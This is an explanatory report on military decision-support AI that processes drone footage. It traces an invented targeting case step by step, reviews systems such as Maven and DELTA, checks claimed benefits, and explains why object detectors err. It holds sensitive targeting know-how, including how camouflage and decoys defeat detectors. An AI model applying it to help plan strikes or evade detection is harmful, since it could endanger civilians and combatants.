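# Military AI that turns drone footage into battlefield decision support: how it works, what it promises and how it fails

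## From drone video to a commander's decision: the steps and who takes them

For years, armies could learn from drone video only if a person watched it. Software now does part of that work. A trained image model marks vehicles and people in the footage. Other programs put these detections on a shared map, combine them with radio intercepts, satellite pictures and reports from troops, and suggest what a commander might look at or do next. Such software is a decision-support system, which means that it processes data and offers information or recommendations, while a person decides. Whether a commander should rely on it depends on what happens at each step between the camera and the decision, and on who is responsible for that step.

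Armies turned to software because they had too much video. *Over 50,000 video streams monthly*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, gives the figure that journalists quote most often. Yurii Myronenko, then a deputy minister of defence, told a 2025 summit in Lviv that fixed-wing drones along the front line generate over 50,000 video streams each month. UNITED24 Media cited the same ministry page in October 2026, in *What Can Ukraine's Battlefield AI Do?*, but attributed the streams more loosely to "unmanned systems" in general. Myronenko's count covers only fixed-wing aircraft, not the small quadcopters that front-line units fly everywhere, so the true volume of video is larger.

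Myronenko gave no average length for a stream. If it is one hour, 50,000 hours a month comes to about 1,670 hours a day, and an army needs more than 200 analysts on duty every day, each watching one screen for eight hours, to see each stream once. At three hours a stream, it needs about 625. None of them would have time to search older footage. Oleksandr Dmitriev, who founded OCHI, a Ukrainian non-profit system that collects video from more than 15,000 drone crews, estimates its archive at 2 million hours, or 228 years of continuous viewing, as the Hungarian outlet 444 reported in *AI a fronton* (2026). That is a founder's estimate of his own system, but even a tenth of it would be almost 23 years of continuous viewing.

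### One truck, eight steps

This section uses an invented case to show how the work is done. Armies divide it differently and give the roles different names, so those described here are typical and do not follow any one army's doctrine.

At 06:40 a fixed-wing drone passes over a farm behind the enemy's line and films a covered truck under the trees beside a barn. The drone crew, usually a pilot and a camera operator, chose the route, height and zoom. Those choices limit every later step, because software cannot find a truck that the camera never filmed. It also cannot restore detail lost over a weak radio link.

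The video then goes to a detector, an image model trained to mark objects in a video frame and name their class. The detector draws a box round the truck and labels it "military truck", with a confidence score of 0.81. This score can be read as an 81 per cent chance that the label is right only if somebody has compared the model's scores with known answers and found that labels scored around 0.81 are correct about 81 per cent of the time. Engineers call this agreement between confidence and accuracy calibration. Before any analyst looks at the truck, somebody has also chosen the threshold score below which the software raises no alert.

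Testers measure a detector's performance by its recall and precision. Suppose the drone flies over ten military trucks and the software raises twelve alerts, eight of them correct and each for a different truck. Recall, the share of objects present that the system finds, is eight out of ten, or 80 per cent. Precision, the share of alerts that are correct, is eight out of twelve, or 67 per cent. Lowering the threshold for an alert usually raises recall and lowers precision. Neither figure is a reliable guide to performance in different conditions. A model trained on summer footage, for example, may do much worse over snow because of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it processes in use.

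While the drone circles, the software links the boxes from successive frames into a track, a series of detections it treats as the same object. An analyst sees the box and can confirm it, correct it or leave it unchanged.

To put the truck on a map, software calculates its ground coordinates from the drone's position, the camera's direction and the height of the terrain. This is called geolocation, and an error in any of the inputs puts the truck in the wrong place on the map. The analyst, or a program the analyst supervises, then adds the truck to the common operating picture, the shared digital map on which units see merged reports of friendly and enemy positions. The entry should include its provenance, which is a record of where the information came from and when. In this case, it came from a single pass by one drone at 06:40.

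At the command post, where a commander's staff run operations, intelligence officers already hold other reports about the area. A radio intercept from the previous evening puts a supply unit within a kilometre of the farm. A satellite picture two days old shows a truck-sized shape beside the same barn. Data fusion combines reports from several sensors or databases into one estimate of what is where. The hard part is deciding which reports concern the same thing. These might concern one truck, two trucks, or a truck and a tractor. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says its AI processes radar data, artillery information, acoustic signals, intelligence reports and historical records as well as video. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, also describes Griselda, a text-analysis tool that draws intelligence from group chats and intercepted Russian communications.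 CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* explains how such tools feed the shared picture.

By eight o'clock the map of this sector shows 140 enemy items, and the commander has time for only a handful. Decision-support software may rank them and put the truck near the top because its position fits the reported supply unit. The software may suggest that the crew fly past again, or it may make a target nomination. A target nomination is a proposal, by a person or a system, that something be considered for attack. Command-post staff decide whether to take a nomination further.

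An analyst now has to review the detection, reopening the video to look for what the label leaves out, such as markings, people and what else stands in the yard. If an attack is in question, the staff need positive identification, which means reasonable certainty, under the rules in force, that an object or person is a lawful target. A detection box with a confidence score of 0.81 does not provide that certainty. Reviewers can err through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking, or through algorithm aversion, the tendency to discount the output even when it is the better guide. A legal adviser tells the commander whether, on the facts presented, the law allows an attack and under what conditions. The adviser depends on the staff for those facts, so if the map shows the two-day-old satellite picture as this morning's, the adviser will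 be misled along with everyone else.

A commander with authority over attacks of that kind makes the decision. In this case the second pass, at 08:25, shows two people in work clothes loading crates of vegetables, and the commander rules out the truck as a target. If it had shown soldiers unloading ammunition, the commander could have ordered an attack or waited to see where the truck went next.

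Last, someone at the command post records the outcome. Dropped cases need a record as much as strikes do, or the system will flag the same truck as a new detection the next day. In June 2026, Ukrainian troops entered more than 200,000 drone hits into their army's shared system, an average of over 6,600 a day, according to UA.News in *Ukraina zapewni Niemcom dostęp do cyfrowego systemu bojowego DELTA*. Ukraine has also trained automatic target detection on five million frames collected by the same system, as the news agency РБК-Україна reported in *У Міноборони створять ШІ, що прогнозуватиме дії ворога*. If nobody corrects a wrong label, later detectors can be trained on the error.

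### Decision support, guidance and autonomous weapons

News reports often use "military AI" for any of three things that differ in who picks the object and what happens if nobody touches the controls.

A decision-support system produces a mark on a screen or a line in a list, and nothing happens to the truck until a person acts. The software can still be wrong, and a person who relies on it can do great harm.

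Guidance software steers a drone to a target that a person has already chosen. Ukrainian sources call the most common form last-mile guidance. The operator picks a target, such as a truck, the drone locks on to it, and the software flies the last stretch to defeat jamming. UNN's *More than 70 artificial intelligence systems help the Defense Forces strike targets*, which relays information from Ukraine's defence ministry, says the drone keeps its lock and continues towards the target even after it loses contact with the operator. The operator may then be unable to call off the strike.

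The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Such a system can therefore attack a target that no person has looked at.

These distinctions are less clear in Ukrainian usage. CSIS researchers, who interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers, found that Ukraine had no formal definition of an autonomous weapon and that people there often said "autonomous" when they meant "unmanned". At the time, humans still made the decisions to engage targets, and most systems did not find, select and engage targets on their own. In the Ukrainian defence ministry's *AI-driven army*, Danylo Tsvok, who heads the ministry's AI centre, separates data-driven decision-making from AI that supports strikes. The ministry puts target identification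 and damage assessment in the strike category, along with guidance. This report instead counts a program that identifies a truck for an analyst as decision support.

People confuse decision support with autonomous weapons partly because the two share some technology. The same kind of detector can run on a server at a command post, where it produces alerts for someone to check, or on a chip aboard an attack drone, where it becomes part of an autonomous weapon if it is connected to the guidance system and left to choose targets. This report covers only decision support, and accuracy figures for drones that home in on their targets are little help in judging it.

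### The main systems

Project Maven, an American military project, began with drone video. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, recounts its history. Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel working at the Pentagon, wanted AI to process drone footage. A colleague paid a startup $120,000 to train a model on unclassified video, and the resulting demonstration put a white dot on the screen whenever a specific object appeared. The demonstration impressed Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense, who approved the project in April 2017. Before the end of that year the team had deployed detectors with special operators in Somalia, who found the software useless and disconnected it. Operators later accepted it for some uses. During one live raid an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom every human screener had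 missed, although Maven's detections were still wrong more than half the time. In this early form Maven covered little more than the detection step, and units saw its detection boxes in the video viewers they already had.

The Maven Smart System began as an attempt to build a dedicated platform for those detections. Cukor started work on it in 2018 with several organisations, including Palantir, an American data-software company whose prototype largely won out. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing it for targeting in 2020. From the spring of 2022 the corps used it to pass Ukraine what American officers called "points of interest", packages that often included the elevation, a time stamp and a slightly imprecise location for a potential target. All the US armed services now use the system, and it reportedly supported American operations against Iran and in Venezuela in the first half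 of 2026. "Maven" in a news story may therefore mean a detector from 2017 or a platform that covers most of the chain, and a finding about one is weak evidence about the other. The platform can leave the person very little to do. One officer quoted by Kraus described agreeing with the algorithm's conclusions in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." General Chris Donahue, who commanded the corps during its support for Ukraine, later agreed that Maven was a weapons system. Under the definitions above, it is decision support only as long as the person accepting its conclusions is really making the decision.

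DELTA is Ukraine's shared map and the main Ukrainian example of a common operating picture. Members of the organisation Aerorozvidka began the work in 2014 and 2015, at first mainly as a digital map on which troops recorded Russian positions. For lack of verification, wrong entries piled up until commanders could not tell which reported vehicles were real, according to TechRadar's *Better than Palantir*. The developers later added about 350 surveillance cameras and satellite intelligence. The military leadership disbanded the unit behind DELTA in January 2021, and the system had only about 50 registered users when Russia launched its full-scale invasion thirteen months later. It now has more than 200,000, and in August 2025 the defence minister authorised it for all levels of the forces. DELTA now also includes planning tools and a video-streaming module named VEZHA.

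Avengers is the detector that runs inside VEZHA. The defence ministry's Innovation Center built it to find enemy vehicles and equipment in video from drones and fixed cameras. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reported in *12 000 enemy targets are detected by the Ukrainian military weekly* that Avengers was detecting that many targets a week around September 2024. Avengers Labs, despite the similar name, is a separate platform on which companies and partner countries train and test their own models on Ukrainian combat footage without being able to download it. Ukraine is merging it with a second training platform, Brave1 Dataroom, as UA.News reported in *Ukraina integruje platformy sztucznej inteligencji służące do rozpoznawania celów powietrznych*. Tsvok told LB.ua (2026) that the DELTA team gathers and structures the data, while Avengers and the Dataroom give manufacturers access to specific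 datasets.

SPECTR, made by the Defense AI Center A1, works at a later step, where software makes recommendations. The ministry set up the centre, which Tsvok heads, in March 2026 with British government support. The centre intends SPECTR to analyse combat data, find patterns, draft recommendations for planning operations and take over routine headquarters work. Several combat units were already testing it when UNN published *It will predict the enemy's actions* in September 2026. *How Ukraine's New SPECTR AI Platform Aims to Outsmart Russian Forces*, from UNITED24 Media, adds that it will run inside software the forces already use and on local devices for sensitive data. The Central Research Institute's Marichka, a separate Ukrainian planning aid, had run only on test data when TechRadar described it in *Ukraine's new Marichka AI targets the one layer of its war stack*.

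NATO acquired its own version of the Maven Smart System in 2025. Germany signed a letter of intent in November 2026 to become the first foreign user of DELTA, but it needs a further agreement before it gets access (Defence24's *Germany to be first to deploy Ukrainian combat system*). Russia has stopped giving priority to a single, comprehensive automated command system, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*.

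## Checking what the systems are claimed to deliver

Armies and manufacturers say these systems cut the time analysts spend searching footage, help tired crews miss less, let a small staff do the work of a large one, let commanders handle more targets, and help people notice civilians and friendly troops before a strike. Nearly all the published figures come from the ministry, unit or company that runs or sells the system. They may still be right, but anyone relying on a figure needs to know who measured it and what they compared the system with (the baseline).

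It also matters whether a figure measures output or outcome. Output is what a system and its users produce, such as detections, nominations or strikes. Outcome is what the army wanted that output to achieve, such as correct decisions or fewer civilians killed. Software can log output automatically, but to learn the outcome somebody usually has to find out what was actually there. In the invented case of the truck beside the barn, a strike on two people loading vegetables would have been counted as one more target hit. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says Avengers detects 12,000 pieces of equipment each week, which is also a measure of output. If four drones film the same tank and nobody merges the reports, that tank may be counted four times.

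### Less time searching

On 28 August 2026 Ukrainian media reported a defence ministry claim that AI saves analysts up to 90 per cent of their time. The claim covers only the stage of looking for signs of the enemy in photos and video, according to UNN's *The Ministry of Defense stated that AI saves up to 90%*. InternetUA's *До 90% швидше* (2026) reported the same claim. "Up to" means 90 per cent is the best case, and the typical saving could be far lower. Neither outlet gave a baseline, the number of analysts or the method of measurement.

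The developers of Clarity, a Ukrainian program that marks suspicious objects on aerial photographs, have compared its speed with that of manual analysis. Mezha's *Ukraine has developed artificial intelligence to detect disguised Russian positions* (2025) reports a company representative's statement that a reconnaissance aircraft returns with 1,500 to 2,000 images, which analysts need up to six hours to process by hand and 20 to 30 minutes with the software. That is a saving of 92 to 94 per cent, close to the ministry's figure, and the manual pace of 11 to 14 seconds an image is plausible. But the company compared the longest manual time with an ordinary run of the software. A buyer would also want to know how many hidden positions each method found in the same photographs, because the time saved would not make up for missing a third of them.

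Without the software, nobody would look at much of the footage. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, published by CSIS, cites a 2022 statement to CSIS by the chief technology officer of Maxar, an American satellite company, that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery. Software that searches imagery nobody would have reviewed doesn't save analysts time, but it does let the army cover more of it. The useful measure is therefore how many real objects the army learns about that it would otherwise have missed.

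Even a true saving of 90 per cent in search time may do little for the commander, because search is only one part of the work. In the truck case, 105 minutes passed between the detection at 06:40 and the second pass at 08:25. If an analyst without software would have needed ten minutes to find the truck in the live video, a 90 per cent saving would have cut the total from 115 minutes to 106. If the truck had instead been somewhere in a batch of photographs that took six hours to search, and the later work still took 105 minutes, the same saving would have cut the total from 465 minutes to 141.

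| | Live video | Batch of photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Search by hand | 10 min | 360 min |
| Search with 90% saved | 1 min | 36 min |
| Verification and all later work | 105 min | 105 min |
| Total by hand | 115 min | 465 min |
| Total with software | 106 min | 141 min |
| Whole process shorter by | 8% | 70% |

Cutting search time by 90 per cent saves more overall when search takes up more of the total time. In the live case, search took about 9 per cent of the total, so the software saves the commander nine minutes. In the other case, search took 77 per cent, so the same software saves more than five hours.

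In a review of Katrina Manson's book on Project Maven, The Spectator Australia mentions a case from the war in Ukraine in which a Russian missile launcher was destroyed 18 minutes after it was spotted. That was fast, but all 18 minutes came after detection, so a better detector would not have shortened them. UNITED24 Media put a detection time of 2.2 seconds in a headline, but cutting that to one second would make no difference that a commander could notice.

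Faster search can also slow verification. An analyst who needs six minutes to check an alert can check ten an hour. If the software raises forty an hour, either the queue grows by thirty every hour or the analyst spends only ninety seconds on each alert. The ministry said that AI also speeds up target assessment and the whole sequence from detecting a target to checking the result of a strike, but the published accounts give no figure for either.

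### Fewer things missed by tired crews

Vladyslav, who runs the Babka reconnaissance-drone project at the Ukrainian company TAF Industries, told the news agency RBC-Ukraine that crews use AI to help spot things they might miss. Experienced crews fly over the same area for months, comparing the ground with what they saw on the previous flight and looking for changes such as fresh vehicle tracks and newly dug trenches. The software highlights anything whose outline resembles a vehicle or a camouflaged position, and analysts at the command post review the video for things the operator was too tired to notice. Vladyslav called the AI an important safety net, but he gave no figure for how much more the crews find with it, and his company makes the drones.

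How much the software adds to a human operator depends on whether they miss the same vehicles. Suppose a tired operator overlooks 20 of 100 vehicles and the software overlooks 30. If they miss vehicles for unrelated reasons, the software will miss about 30 per cent of the operator's 20, leaving about six unseen by both. If camouflage nets hide vehicles from both, all 20 may go unseen. Vladyslav said that nets and terrain easily hide vehicles by day, so some overlap is likely. Because software does not get tired, it should help most when an operator in the sixth hour of a shift overlooks a plainly visible tank.

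Others make the same promise with as little measurement behind it. The Ukrainian ministry says Avengers reduces the risk of errors caused by fatigue. The US Army wants small drones that search an area on their own and send detections to an infantry squad. In *C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS*, Lafontaine (2025) lists less fatigue and faster, more accurate decisions among the project's aims. His evidence from soldiers is one squad leader who tried the system at an exercise and called it "a game changer". The Army had not yet fielded it. The praise suggests that soldiers will keep the system switched on, which matters because the operators in Somalia disconnected Maven's first detectors. Testing whether soldiers then miss less would mean counting what crews miss in recordings that contain known vehicles, early and late in a long shift, with and without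 the software.

### Fewer staff

The boldest staffing claim concerns Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises in which the 18th Airborne Corps tested the Maven Smart System. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reported that the corps, with roughly 20 people in its targeting cell, had matched the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's time-critical targeting cell, which had more than 2,000 staff. Many people regard the 2003 cell as the most efficient in American military history.

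Probasco set out to explain how the Army and its contractors developed the software, and deliberately left out the details of its use. Her team interviewed current and former members of the corps, Pentagon officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one interim development exercise. She does not say what "performance" meant. It could have been targets processed per hour, minutes from detection to firing, or the share of targets correctly identified, and a cell could match its predecessor on one of these measures but do worse on another. The people she interviewed had helped to build or use the system, under a general who judged their progress by targeting efficiency.

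An exercise is also easier than a war. Scarlet Dragon began with simulations and ended with units firing live rounds at practice targets, whereas the 2003 cell worked against an enemy who moved, hid and lived among civilians. The two staff numbers may not cover the same work either. The 20-person cell relied on software from at least 21 companies, whose engineers are not counted. When the corps later supported Ukraine, cloud computing alone cost $1 million a month, according to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Manson's book. A government would therefore save less than the 99% cut in staff suggests.

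The CSIS explainer quotes the comparison at length and calls it the most striking public measure of what the system adds to productivity. It is still one measurement, though a reader who sees it in both the explainer and the original source could easily count it as two.

A large saving of some kind is plausible, because so much of the old work was clerical. Drew Cukor, who ran Project Maven, recalled in March 2026 that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. This is one interested party's recollection, but Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, also described staff moving detections by hand between eight or nine systems before Maven put the work into one. If they are right, much of the gain comes from connecting databases, and an army might get that part without an AI detector. A buyer therefore has reason to ask for the gains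 from connecting databases and from AI detection to be reported separately.

Which jobs disappear also matters. In 2023 and 2024 Manson found people at six points in the corps's decision cycle. She told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that with the Maven Smart System, computers were replacing them at three of those points and leaving a person in a supervisory role at another. The army loses little if the people replaced were retyping coordinates, but if they would have questioned a detection, the savings come from less checking.

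Probasco adds that Army leaders hope firing units will one day make 1,000 high-quality decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. Nobody has demonstrated this. If a cell of 20 people did nothing else, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's attention, or 36 seconds each from two people.

### More targets handled

The 18th Airborne Corps's support for Ukraine was a test in a real war. Kraus, citing Manson's book, reports that the corps sent the Ukrainians 70 points of interest on some days and 267 on its record day. If the corps worked round the clock, it averaged about one every 20 minutes on a 70-point day and about one every five and a half minutes on the record day.

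These numbers describe what the Americans sent. They do not show how many of the objects were still there when the Ukrainians looked, how many the Ukrainians attacked, or how many turned out to be something else. A Ukrainian army officer told Manson that the impact in the months after an upgrade was "huge", Saul David reports in *Literary Review*. By then Maven was helping to find mobile missile launchers and air-defence radars, which are valuable and move often. Manson said in a podcast, *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), that the Ukrainians sometimes responded within seconds of an American find. Her host, Jon Bateman, a former Pentagon adviser, asked whether such systems had changed anything tangible on the battlefield, such as the territory Ukraine held. She replied by distinguishing tactics from strategy and offered no measurement.

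It would be hard to produce one, because other things changed at the same time. The United States gave Ukraine HIMARS, a mobile launcher for GPS-guided rockets, which made it easier to strike targets found with Maven. The corps obtained more satellite imagery, and companies retrained the detectors on pictures of Russian tanks. All of these could have contributed to any rise in destroyed launchers.

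The most quoted figure comes from the 2026 war with Iran. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, reports that US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. CSIS describes this as a tenfold increase over what was possible before the Maven Smart System. *How Project Maven taught the military to love AI*, an article on Manson's book, describes the same day as nearly double the scale of the "shock and awe" attack on Iraq in 2003. These comparisons are hard to reconcile. If "scale" means the number of targets, US forces struck more than 500 in the opening attack of 2003, 14 years before Project Maven existed. The number would then have at most doubled after Maven's arrival.

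The tenfold figure matches another claim Manson reported. *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, an authorised excerpt from her book, cites an unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery for the US government. The official told her that image-recognition software had raised the number of targets the United States could hit in a day from fewer than 100 to 1,000, and that large language models, the text-generating software behind chatbots, had since raised it to 5,000. These figures describe capacity rather than actual strikes. By Manson's recollection, US forces had struck about 6,000 targets in Iran after ten days, an average of 600 a day.

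If 1,000 of the 6,000 fell on the first day, the other nine days averaged about 560. A planned campaign opens with targets already on file, so a first-day total partly reflects earlier work and does not show how fast the staff did it. Manson separates such targets from "dynamic" ones, which move or were not selected in advance. Faster software should make the most difference with dynamic targets, but the totals she quotes do not separate the two kinds. The totals also do not account for the number of aircraft and missiles available, which limits any strike count. Manson told Hendrix that the 1,000 strikes need not be the result of AI. Central Command credits AI with cutting some processes from days or hours to seconds, but Manson's accounts of its statements do not identify those processes.

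A wrongly identified house adds as much to a count of targets struck as a missile launcher does. Bateman compared such totals with body counts, the tallies of enemy dead that the Pentagon mistook for progress in earlier wars. By early April Central Command's total had passed 12,000, and Manson observed that the United States had still not achieved its own aims in Iran. This shows that a military can strike thousands of targets without achieving its aims, but it does not prove that the targeting software failed, since software does not choose the aims of a war.

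### Civilians and friendly troops noticed in time

Supporters also argue that these systems save lives, and they cite one example. According to *Point, click, destroy*, American forces were about to launch a drone strike when an analyst noticed a shepherd walking into the camera's view. It had taken him 40 seconds to see the man. When the Maven team later ran its software on the same video, it detected the shepherd in less than a second. In Texas Public Radio's *The secret campaign within the Pentagon to bring AI into combat* (2026), an interview with Manson, the man is instead a farmer crossing a field, whom the Americans were about to target, and they called the strike off in time.

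In both versions, people stopped the strike. The software's result comes from a replay, so it shows only what Maven might have contributed. Those 39 seconds could matter a great deal when a weapon is about to be released. But this is a single recording, and the team had reason to pick one in which an analyst had been slow. The result also leaves out false alarms. A detector that marks every bush as a person will find every shepherd immediately, but its operators will soon ignore the marks. *Point, click, destroy* reports that Maven was still making ten incorrect detections per square kilometre long after its arrival in Ukraine. Finding a person is also easier than recognising a civilian. The software can mark a man in a field, but somebody still has to work out that he is looking after sheep.

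Manson told Texas Public Radio that the software sometimes also picked out US Marines in a battle quickly enough for their side to confirm they were safe before calling in a missile. In this use, the user at least knows what to look for and can check the result against reported positions. Some Maven veterans claim much more. One who had seen American forces mistakenly attack their own side in 2011 told Manson that an algorithm would never have taken that shot. Another wrote that the ten Afghan civilians killed by a US drone strike in Kabul in 2021 would have lived if resistance at Google had not delayed Maven. Kraus reports both claims. Neither can be tested, because each compares a real disaster with an imagined version in which the software works and people heed it.

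Kraus also gives the sceptics' reply that cheaper and faster targeting may lead commanders to order more strikes, including in places where civilians are at risk. Both sides can be right. Suppose an army without the software carries out 100 strikes and harms civilians in five of them. With the software, it carries out 1,000 and harms civilians in ten. The rate falls from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, but the number of strikes that harm civilians doubles. An army that published only the rate would look more careful despite this increase.

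A supporter could answer that the extra strikes might end a war sooner, or replace artillery fire that would have killed more people. Either is possible, but would have to be shown for a particular war. Bateman, the interviewer, thinks the opposite happened in Gaza, with AI helping Israel to strike at a speed and scale beyond what its military could responsibly process. He offered no casualty figures to support this judgement.

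To settle the argument for any one campaign, an army would have to publish how many strikes it carried out, how many civilians they killed, and an estimate of how many strikes it would have carried out without the software. Manson asks only that the military disclose how long it takes over each decision and how many sources it uses to corroborate each target. Armies could record both with the software they already have. An average of twenty seconds and one source would be hard to defend, though neither figure would prove whether a particular decision was right.

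## Detecting objects in drone video

In the truck case, the detector drew a box, labelled it "military truck" and gave it a score of 0.81. It could do this because people had labelled many other pictures of trucks, and many of a detector's mistakes come from those pictures.

### How a detector learns

Before training, labellers draw a box round every object of interest in the video frames and give each box a class, such as tank, truck or person, from a fixed list. The detector can report only classes on that list. If the list has no entry for tractors, the detector can only ignore a tractor or call it something else, most likely a truck.

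The labellers also need frames with nothing of interest in them, and frames of things that merely resemble a target. A model whose training frames included no haystacks may well mark one as a tank. Pierson, a former director for analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), writes in *Sensing the Threat* (2026) that these negative examples often matter as much as positive ones.

In training, the model produces boxes and classes for a labelled frame. A program measures how far these are from the labellers' answers, then adjusts the model's internal numbers, usually millions of them, to shrink the error slightly. It repeats this for every frame, many times. The model learns to respond to whatever patterns of pixels went with the word "truck" in its training frames. If most of those trucks stood on roads, the road may have become part of the pattern, and a truck in an orchard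 will then score lower.

Developers then test the model on labelled frames that they kept out of training. Under a common rule, a detection counts as correct if the class is right and the box overlaps the labeller's box well enough. They measure overlap by dividing the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover, and usually require at least 0.5. The same position error lowers this score more for small objects. A box 100 pixels square that is three pixels too far right and three too low has an overlap of 0.89 and passes. A box ten pixels square with the same error has an overlap of 0.32, so the test records both a miss and a false alarm, even though an analyst would have found the vehicle with either box.

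### From boxes to alerts and tracks

For each frame, a detector typically produces hundreds of candidate boxes, most with scores near zero. Software removes duplicates around the same object and discards every box below the threshold. In the Maven Smart System, according to CSIS, the remaining detections appear on the user's screen in yellow boxes. If the threshold is 0.40, a truck that scores 0.38 gets no box, just as if the field were empty. The scores can also be misleading. Military Times mentions an experimental US Air Force model whose confidence far exceeded its accuracy.

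The software then links boxes from successive frames into tracks. It predicts where each object should be in the next frame, allowing for the object's and the drone's movement, and looks for a similar-looking box near that position. Linking lets developers require more than one sighting before the software raises an alert. Suppose a detector marks a real truck in 70 per cent of frames and an empty patch of ground in 2 per cent, and the software raises an alert only if the detector marks the same spot in at least two of three frames. If each frame were an independent trial, the system would find the truck 78 per cent of the time and raise a false alarm on the empty patch about 0.1 per cent of the time.

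Extra video frames help a detector find a vehicle less than independent images would, because successive frames are nearly identical. Branches that hide a truck in the first frame still hide it in the third, and a rock that looks like a truck keeps looking like one. Even so, a detector's recall per frame can differ considerably from its recall per vehicle on the same video, and a published percentage may be either.

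Tracking can also fail. When a truck drives under trees and comes out again, the system may treat it as a new object and count it twice. It may also swap the identities of two vehicles that pass close together. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) describes combat footage of a Russian Lancet-3 attack drone that locked on to an armoured vehicle, then diverted at the last minute and struck a pile of debris. The Lancet's software was guiding a weapon, but decision support also depends on linking an object from one frame to the next. If the system swaps a truck with a tractor, the "confirmed" label an analyst gave the truck can move to the tractor, and she may follow the wrong vehicle.

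### Why drone video is difficult

Objects in drone video are often only a few pixels wide. A camera three kilometres from a truck, with a ten-degree field of view, covers a strip about 525 metres wide. If the video is 1,920 pixels across, each pixel covers 27 centimetres, so a seven-metre truck spans 26 pixels and a person half a metre wide spans two. If a weak radio link forces the crew to halve the resolution, the truck spans only 13 pixels and the person one.

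Cheap wide-angle cameras reach this limit much sooner. According to the Institute for the Study of War, a Ukrainian manufacturer told interviewers in May 2025 that the cameras on first-person-view drones, the small craft that pilots fly by live video, cannot recognise targets at 500 metres. This is plausible, because with a 120-degree lens and a picture 1,280 pixels wide, a seven-metre truck at that distance is about five pixels long.

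Many detectors lose still more detail by shrinking each frame to a standard size before they process it. Shrinking a 1,920-pixel frame to 640 pixels reduces the 26-pixel truck to nine. Developers can avoid this by cutting the frame into overlapping full-resolution tiles and running the detector on each one. If the tiles are 640 pixels square and overlap by a fifth, the detector must run eight times instead of once for a frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels. *LAF-YOLOv10 with Partial Convolution Backbone, Attention-Guided Feature Pyramid, Auxiliary P2 Head* (2026) notes that tiling improves recall for small objects but multiplies the computing.

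The same paper cites a survey by Rekavandi and colleagues of more than 60 small-object detectors built on transformers, a newer model design. These detectors consistently outperformed older convolutional networks but needed too much computing to run in real time on drones. The paper concludes that nobody has yet built a detector that is highly accurate in aerial scenes and needs little computing. An army can run a larger model on a server at the command post, but the video is compressed for the radio link before it gets there. A detector on the drone can use the original video but has to run on a much smaller chip.

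Drones also film from changing heights and at a slant, so one truck can appear as a roof, a side or a corner. Trees or walls may hide half of it. *Light-Weight Cross-Modal Enhancement Method with Benchmark Construction for UAV-based Open-Vocabulary Object Detection* (2025) names small objects and partial concealment as particular challenges of detection from drones. A sudden turn of the camera blurs the picture. When the video connection drops frames, a vehicle seems to jump, and the software may fail to recognize it as the same vehicle. In Ukraine, according to Proto Thema's *Avengers Labs*, a tank may be under branches, nets and improvised protection, so that a thermal camera shows only a small part of it, and the drone's movement or interference may blur the picture further.

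At night, crews switch to thermal cameras, which record heat. *Early versus Late RGB-Infrared Fusion for Counter-UAV Detection* (2026), a paper on detecting drones, explains that detectors using only visible light do worse in the dark and in bad weather. But thermal video shows no colour and few markings, and a truck that has stood cold all night may be barely warmer than the ground. Developers also have to train the detector on thermal footage, because vehicles look quite different in it than in daylight video. Smoke can hide a vehicle completely, and snow changes both its outline and its surroundings.

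Unlike bad weather, camouflage and decoys are deliberate attempts to cause errors. Camouflage hides the visual patterns that a detector has learned to associate with a tank, and decoys imitate them. Training rewards the detector for labeling those patterns "tank", so it can score well in ordinary tests and still be fooled by a dummy. Pierson warns that models trained on a fixed set of images can quickly become obsolete as adversaries modify their equipment and use deception.

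Some newer detectors don't use a fixed class list. Developers train these vision-language models on pictures paired with text, and the model turns both image regions and written phrases into lists of numbers that it can compare. An analyst could type "truck with a crane", and the software would mark the regions that match best. This is useful when something new appears at the front and nobody has labeled examples yet. Pierson says that large general-purpose models have already reduced the need for purpose-made labels. But nobody will have measured recall for a newly typed phrase, and a slightly different phrase may return different objects. Flexible wording also doesn't make a person who is two pixels wide easier to detect.

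### Why most alerts can be wrong

Suppose software cuts a drone's video into 10,000 image tiles, of which 100 contain a military vehicle. The detector's recall is 70 per cent, so it finds 70 of these and misses 30. Assume that it also raises a false alarm on 2 per cent of the 9,900 tiles without a military vehicle, or 198 tiles. The analyst receives 268 alerts, of which 70, or about 26 per cent, are correct.

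Nearly three alerts in four are wrong, even though the detector handles 98 per cent of the empty tiles correctly, because empty tiles far outnumber those with vehicles. Over an assembly area where 1,000 of the 10,000 tiles contain a vehicle, the same detector gives 700 correct alerts and 180 false ones, a precision of 80 per cent. Over a quiet sector with only ten such tiles, it gives seven correct alerts and about 200 false ones, a precision of 3 per cent. A unit that moves from the first area to the second could easily mistake this drop in precision for a fault caused by a software update.

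Whoever sets the threshold chooses the trade-off between misses and false alarms. The middle row below is the example above, and the other two rows use invented but reasonable rates. The last column assumes that each alert takes six minutes to check.

| Threshold | Vehicles found | Vehicles missed | False alarms | Share of alerts correct | Time to check all alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 85 | 15 | 594 | 13% | 68 hours |
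| Middle | 70 | 30 | 198 | 26% | 27 hours |
| High | 50 | 50 | 30 | 63% | 8 hours |

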